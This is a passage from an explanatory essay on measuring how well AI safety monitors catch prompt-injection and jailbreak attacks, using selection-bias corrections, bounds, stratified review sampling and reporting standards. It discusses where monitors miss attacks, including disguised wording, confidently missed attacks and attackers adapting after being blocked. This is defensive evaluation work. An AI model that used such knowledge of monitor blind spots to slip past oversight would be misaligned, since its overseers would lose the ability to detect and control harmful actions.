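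Suppose the analyst also learns that half of all attempts are severe. If each missed attempt in the log stands for *k* attempts, then 375 + 25*k* must equal 250 + 50*k*, so *k* is 5 and the catch rates are 75% and 50%. But if people were more likely to log a severe miss than a mild one, both the odds ratio and these estimates would be wrong.

### Bounds on what was blocked

When the assumptions behind a correction are doubtful, an analyst can calculate the highest and lowest values that fit the data. In the example of 10,000 sessions, suppose that the monitor blocked all 200 it flagged, and that both of the missed attacks reviewers found had worked, so that about 40 working attacks got through.

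Anywhere from none to all of the 100 blocked attacks might have worked. The catch rate on working attacks is therefore between 0% and 71%, even without allowing for sampling error in the estimate of 40. Replaying the blocked attacks against an isolated copy of the target model would narrow this range.

Bounds can be much tighter for a comparison between two monitors. D'Amour explains that when a new, offline system is compared with a live one, the uncertainty from missing outcomes is proportional to the share of cases that the live system rejects and the new one would accept. If a new monitor would allow 10 of the 100 blocked attacks, then between 0 and 10 more attacks would succeed. An operator might accept that risk without knowing either monitor's catch rate.

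The same approach applies to data that contain only successes. Suppose an analyst knows that attackers made 1,000 attempts, 360 worked, and the monitor flagged 110 of those 360. The monitor then caught between 11% of all attempts, if it flagged none of the 640 failures, and 75%, if it flagged all of them.

The range narrows if the analyst assumes that flagged attempts work no more often than missed ones. The catch rate among all attempts must then be at least as high as the catch rate among working attacks, so it lies between 31% and 75%. This assumption would fit the results from Luo and colleagues but not those from the LLMail-Inject contest, so the analyst would need a reason to make it.

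### How wrong would an assumption have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* shows how a conclusion changes as an uncertain assumption varies. In the last example, the overall catch rate is 11% plus 0.64 times the unknown catch rate among failed attempts. If an operator needs the monitor to catch at least 40% of all attempts, the monitor must catch at least 45% of the failed ones. Running it on a small random sample of failed attempts might be enough to check that.

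The method can also test whether selection explains why severe attacks appear to escape being flagged. In the invented example, the odds ratio between an attack's severity and its being flagged is 0.15 among attacks that work. Dividing this by the selection factor introduced earlier gives the odds ratio among all attempts.

| Assumed selection factor | Odds ratio among all attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
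| 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |

Selection can explain the whole association only if the factor is 0.15 or less. For example, if flagged mild attempts succeed two thirds as often as missed mild ones, flagged severe attempts would have to succeed at most a tenth as often as missed severe ones. An analyst who finds such a large difference implausible has reason to suspect that the monitor really is worse at catching severe attacks.

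### Comparing monitors that block different amounts

Lenient decision-makers accept some cases that stricter ones would reject, so their cases can supply some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference in a method called *contraction*, which starts with the cases that a lenient decision-maker accepted. A model then rejects the cases it rates riskiest until its acceptance rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker, and the analyst compares the outcomes of the remaining cases with those of the cases the stricter decision-maker accepted.

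Suppose an operator randomly divides traffic into two groups of 10,000 sessions. A lenient monitor blocks 100 sessions in one group and lets through 50 working attacks. A strict monitor blocks 300 sessions in the other and lets through 30. To test a new monitor, the operator takes the 9,900 sessions that the lenient monitor allowed and removes the 200 that the new monitor scores highest. Both groups now have 9,700 sessions left. If 25 working attacks remain in the lenient group, adding the new monitor to the lenient one would have done better than the strict monitor.

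The operator can also compare the two live monitors directly. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that a randomised trial can identify the difference in performance between two live decision systems even when many outcomes are missing. Because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number of attacks would have worked in each without a monitor. The strict monitor therefore prevented about 20 more successful attacks than the lenient one.

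But we can't calculate either monitor's catch rate from the trial. If 60 attacks would have worked in each group, the lenient monitor caught 17% of them and the strict one caught 50%. If 500 would have worked, they caught 90% and 94%.

These comparisons also assume that a decision about one session does not affect other sessions, which may be false when attackers can retry. An attacker blocked by the strict monitor might open a new session in the lenient group. The lenient monitor would then let through more attacks than it would if used alone, and the strict monitor would look better than it is.

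### Heckman's model

In 1979, the economist James Heckman developed a correction for selection that depends on unmeasured factors. A standard application is the study of women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who have jobs. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) shows that in one common version of this problem, no correction is possible without assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships between variables. Heckman's method assumes that these relationships are linear and that the unmeasured factors are normally distributed.

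For a monitor, the score takes the place of the wage and success takes the place of having a job. Suppose that an attempt works when some unmeasured quantity is above a limit, and that this quantity and the score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores among all attempts. Then

average score among working attacks = μ + ρσλ,

where λ is the same quantity as in the earlier calculation for truncated normal distributions, and depends only on the share of attempts that work.

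If μ is 5, σ is 2, ρ is −0.5 and 36% of attempts work, then λ is 1.04 and working attacks have an average score of 3.96. An analyst who knew ρ and σ could add back the missing 1.04 points. In Heckman's two-step method, the analyst first uses all the attempts to model which ones succeed, and calculates λ for each working attack. The analyst then regresses the scores of the working attacks alone on λ and any measured features, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

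The regression is much more reliable if some variable affects success but not the score. For a monitor that reads only the request, the choice of target model could be that variable. Suppose an experimenter sends the same attempts to a second target model, on which only 5% work, and ρ is the same for both models. For the second model, λ is 2.06 and the average score among working attacks is 2.94. This λ is 1.02 higher than for the first model, and the average score is 1.02 points lower, so ρσ is −1. Adding each model's λ to its average score gives 5, the mean score among all attempts.

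That answer depends on the normal distribution, which makes the average score change linearly with λ. Real scores may bunch at a few values, and the monitor in the invented example gives only two. Testing a third target model could partly check the assumptions. If 70% of attempts worked on it, the average score among working attacks should be about 4.5. A very different average would mean that at least one assumption was wrong.

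## Sampling and reporting attacks so that results can be interpreted

Weighting, bounds and Heckman's model are ways to compensate for information that someone threw away or never collected. A tester who plans ahead can record most of that information and then find the catch rates among all attempts and among working attacks by counting.

### Record every attempt

Testers should record every attempt, including failures, and the rule for including each one, such as "every message that 40 paid testers sent in June". If they later drop duplicates or attempts that got no reply, they should note how many they dropped and why. An analyst can use those counts to calculate selection probabilities.

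The log should also record the text of each try, the target model and its settings, the response and the judge's verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that faulty comparisons are often impossible to repair without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not detailed enough. If a log records only that an attack worked at least once in eight tries, nobody can work out how often it succeeds on a single try.

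*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the document Anthropic published with Claude 2. The document reports harmful results for four of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. It doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to someone using the model.

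### Measure success, score and severity separately

The direct test of severity described earlier needs three separate measurements of each attempt: whether it works with the monitor off, what score the monitor gives it, and how severe it is. If the monitor reads an agent's actions, it has to score the same run that was used to judge success, because another run of the same attack may go differently.

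The person who grades an attack's severity should not know its outcome or the monitor's score. A grader who sees a high score may rate the attack as more severe, and the monitor's scores will then appear to track severity.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI scanners that look for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent can find it, and people graded the severity of each flaw from 0 to 3. The scanners nearly always flagged serious flaws more often than minor ones. But in the final test, the graders could see the scanners' output, which may explain some of the agreement.

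Severity is partly a matter of opinion, so one grader is not enough. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), two safety experts independently reviewed prompts that a language model had already sorted. A prompt counted as borderline or harmful only if both experts agreed, after discussion if necessary.

### Cross disguise with severity

If most of the severe requests in a test are blunt and most of the mild ones are disguised, a tester can't tell whether the monitor responds to severity or to bluntness. Testers can separate the two by using every kind of disguise at every level of severity. Mariaccia and colleagues used a grid of this sort, with direct and disguised prompts at each of three levels of harm.

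*BELLS-O* started from 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless, and applied the same nine disguises or groups of disguises to each. The harmless requests show whether a monitor is reacting to the disguise itself. This design would have produced 6,480 prompts, but 74 failed a quality check after repeated attempts. All 74 were translations into less widely used languages, about a tenth of that group. Reports should include losses like this because they create a small selection effect of their own.

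The 1,000 attempts in the invented example already form a grid, with 250 in each cell. Among all attempts, the odds ratio between severity and flags is 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.28. Among working attacks, it is 0.15, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.30. The second estimate is less precise because only ten obvious severe attacks worked. To get 40, the tester would need 1,000 attempts in that cell alone.

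Putting the same number of attacks in each cell makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't match real traffic. If 80% of real attempts were disguised, this monitor would catch 20% of all attempts, not 50%. Testers should publish the result for each cell so that readers can weight the results by their own mix of attacks.

The test also needs several target models, because the selection gap can differ between them. *BELLS-O* leaves out prompts optimised against a particular model, on the grounds that a monitor's score on them reflects that model as much as the monitor's ability. I would rather keep them, since real attackers may use them. The tester can record which model each attack was developed on, run it on all the targets, and report the results on the original model separately.

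### Variants of one attack are not independent

A tester learns much less from 20 rewordings of one request than from 20 different requests, because a monitor that catches one rewording will probably catch most of the others. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small language model and maths problems built from templates. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With the ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

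Survey statisticians describe this loss of precision with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of variants in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a separate set of problems. The design effect for ten variants is then 7.7, so the 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 independent ones.

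Suppose a test has 1,000 attack attempts, with 20 variants of each of 50 goals, and the correlation ρ between outcomes for the same goal is 0.3. The design effect is 6.7 and the effective sample size is 149. A catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of 8 percentage points, compared with 3 if the attempts were independent. Adding goals would reduce the margin of error much more than adding variants.

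A common way to calculate an interval is to resample whole families instead of single cases, but this works badly with few families. In Qiu's tests, such intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time with coding tasks from only two software projects. Widening the ordinary intervals using a value of ρ from earlier data worked better, and raised coverage on the maths problems to between 93% and 98%.

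However, that correction did not widen the intervals enough when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 tries succeeded. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. Testers often use the same kind of rule to count successful attacks, so they should check the correction on their own data before relying on it.

Attempts by the same attacker also form a cluster. In the agent contest described earlier, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks. When each goal has several attackers and each attacker pursues several goals, a standard method is to calculate the variance with attempts grouped by goal, by attacker, and by goal-attacker pair, then add the first two results and subtract the third.

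The right width for the interval also depends on the claim. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions it represents. The choice of goals adds no uncertainty if a tester is reporting only how a monitor did on these 1,000 attempts. But if the claim is about attacks in general, the goals and attackers are samples, and the interval has to account for how much results vary across them.

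### Choose sessions for review by score

Testers can't label every session in live traffic, so they have to choose which ones to review. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, the monitor caught 100 attacks. Reviewers checked a random 490 of the 9,800 unflagged sessions and estimated that the monitor had missed about 40 attacks, with a standard error of about 28.

The monitor's scores can make the same 490 reviews more useful. Suppose 1,800 of the unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold and 2% of them are attacks, while the other 8,000 scored lower and 0.05% of them are attacks. The upper band then has 36 missed attacks and the lower band has 4. Reviewers pick sessions at random within each band and weight each one by the number of sessions in its band divided by the number reviewed there.

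This method, *stratified sampling*, gives an unbiased estimate even when the scores are poor, though poor scores waste effort. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for a similar design, the scores only divide up the population, and random sampling within each group makes the estimate valid.

Let *N* be the number of sessions in a band, *a* the share that are attacks and *n* the number of reviews. Ignoring a small correction for sampling from a finite number of sessions,

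standard error = square root of the sum over bands of *N*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*.

The error is smallest when the number of reviews in each band is proportional to *N*√(*a*(1 − *a*)), which is called Neyman allocation. This quantity is 252 for the upper band and 179 for the lower band, so the best split is about 287 reviews for the upper band and 203 for the lower.

| Reviews in upper band | Reviews in lower band | Attacks found, on average | Standard error of missed attacks |
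|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring bands | | 2.0 | 28 |
| 90 | 400 | 2.0 | 28 |
| 245 | 245 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 287 | 203 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 470 | 20 | 9.4 | 42 |

A simple random sample would need about 1,030 reviews to match the best split. Splitting the reviews in proportion to band size, as in the second row, is barely better than simple random sampling. The split in the last row finds the most attacks but gives the worst estimate, because a single attack in the lower band would count as 400. A team might reasonably choose that split to stop attacks, but should not use it to measure its catch rate.

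The best split depends on attack rates that nobody knows in advance, so *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) considers it generally infeasible. In the example, though, an equal split does almost as well.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro instead allocate reviews to each band in proportion to its size, then favour the cases within each band that are most likely to be errors. With 100 labels, on a handwritten digit classifier with a 1% error rate, this cut the mean squared error of the estimate to about a ninth of that from random sampling. But on a small breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by score without dividing them into bands did slightly worse than random sampling.

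Research on *active testing*, which chooses the most informative cases to label, deals with the same problem. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a plain average of cases chosen this way is biased, so the estimate needs weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, describe a problem with these weights. If the model that guides the choice is confident about a case that is actually uncertain, that case is unlikely to be selected but gets a huge weight if it is. Attacks that a monitor confidently misses are cases of this kind.

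Liu and colleagues group cases into bands by a smaller model's uncertainty instead of weighting each case individually. They use the consistency of that model's answers to estimate how best to divide the labels among the bands, and they reserve some labels for the band where the model seems most certain. On average, this method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision.

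Scores can also help correct the estimate after the review. The correction starts from the average score in each band and adjusts it by the average error among the labelled cases. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) separates the benefit of this correction from the benefit of choosing cases by score. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines the two methods. But if the reviewers find no attacks in a band, there are no examples of missed attacks to base the correction on.

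Mohl and colleagues tried stratified sampling. They calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate a scanner's catch rate usefully. If 10% of the records had a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen records to find that many. They instead aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark, and weighted the results to account for each record's chance of selection. They still struggled to reach 100 confirmed flaws, and one scanner's estimated catch rate of 74% had an interval from 42% to 100%.

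### Confident misses stay hard to count

Even the best split gives little information about how many attacks are in the lower band. The 203 reviews in that band have about a 10% chance of including any of its four attacks. If they include one, the estimate for the band is 39 attacks, and if they include none, it is zero.

Finding no attacks in the sample would not prove that the lower band has none, either. Even if the band contained 116 attacks, which would make the monitor's catch rate 40% instead of 71%, 203 reviews would find none of them about 5% of the time.

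Reviewers can find more attacks by reading more sessions, but this is slow. At a rate of 0.05%, they find one attack for every 2,000 sessions, so collecting 20 confident misses would take about 40,000 reviews, spread over several batches of traffic.

A second monitor that works differently could narrow the search. If it flagged 100 of the 8,000 sessions, including three of the four attacks, reviewers could find those three by reading the 100. Attacks that both monitors miss would be as hard to find as before. Testers can also send known attacks through the system and count how many score in the lower band. This measures how often the monitor confidently misses those attacks, but not how many real attacks are in the traffic.

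### What a clean result proves

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. Kaur calculates how far such a result should change someone's mind about the rate of harmful responses. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A harmless response has a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 0.995 in the second, so *n* harmless responses in a row multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by

(0.99 / 0.995)^*n*.

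When *n* is 458, this is about 0.1. A clean result on 458 independent prompts therefore shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower rate, so even odds become ten to one.

The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. A tester would need 460,514 clean results to shift the odds tenfold from a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 toward half that rate. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the practical limit, which would be too few for a tenfold shift when the harm is rarer than about 1 in 22,000. This limit is an assumption, and cheaper testing would raise it, but no benchmark of realistic size would be large enough for far rarer harms.

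A test can be reassuring even if it finds a harmful response. One harmful response among 520 prompts would still favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, since a 1% rate would usually produce about five. Comparing two systems takes far more data. Kaur estimates that each system needs about 3,700 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 0.5%.

Tests often include too few severe attacks to show that a monitor rarely misses them. If a monitor flags all 50 working attacks in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 5.8%. If only ten of those attacks were severe, the upper bound for severe attacks is 26%. Both figures assume that the attacks are independent.

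An expert who tries 100 versions of an attack, adjusting each based on the last, has therefore run only one trial in Kaur's terms. One such trial can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, if a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Testers can estimate the team's success rate against unsafe systems by having it attack a system they know to be weak, but its success rate against acceptable systems is harder to measure.

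### Attacks that nobody tried

Kaur also points out that we can't infer anything about harm in real use from a clean test without some assumption linking the two. Harmful requests might be very rare in the test and common outside it. Reweighting can correct the mix if the test includes every kind of attack that matters, but it can't account for attacks that nobody tried.

New attacks may be much harder to catch than familiar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on public benchmark prompts and on new ones. All ten did substantially worse on the new prompts, and the model with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the models' training data. If so, no reweighting of the public prompts would have predicted the lower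 figure.

Reweighting also cannot predict how attackers will respond to a monitor. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23.0% depending on the process that generated the attacks.

An analyst can work through scenarios, such as the earlier one in which attackers switch to disguised wording, but can't tell from the existing data how many would switch or whether they would invent a disguise that the test never included. After a monitor goes into use, testers therefore need to collect new attacks from people who know how it works and report those results separately from the old ones.

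### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and cases tested. The table lists the minimum to report for a monitor, with values from the invented example. The intervals are calculated as if every attempt were independent.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who made the attempts, what they knew about the monitor, and what testers left out | 1,000 attempts, 250 for each combination of wording and severity, none left out |
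| Success rule | Target model, number of tries, and the judge's error rates | One target model, one try, monitor off, no judging errors |
| Denominator | Numbers of attempts, working attacks, goals and attackers | 1,000 attempts and 360 working attacks; goals and attackers not specified |
| Catch rate, all attempts | The rate and the false positive rate at the same threshold | 50%, with 1% false positives |
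| Catch rate, working attacks | The rate at the same threshold, for each target model | 31% |
| Severity breakdown | Both catch rates at each level, with blind grading | Mild: 50% of all, 40% of working; severe: 50% of all, 9% of working |
| Weights | Selection probabilities and effective sample size | None needed, since testers scored and ran every attempt |
| 95% intervals | The interval for each rate, and the unit treated as independent | All attempts: 47–53%; working: 26–35%; severe working: 5–16% |
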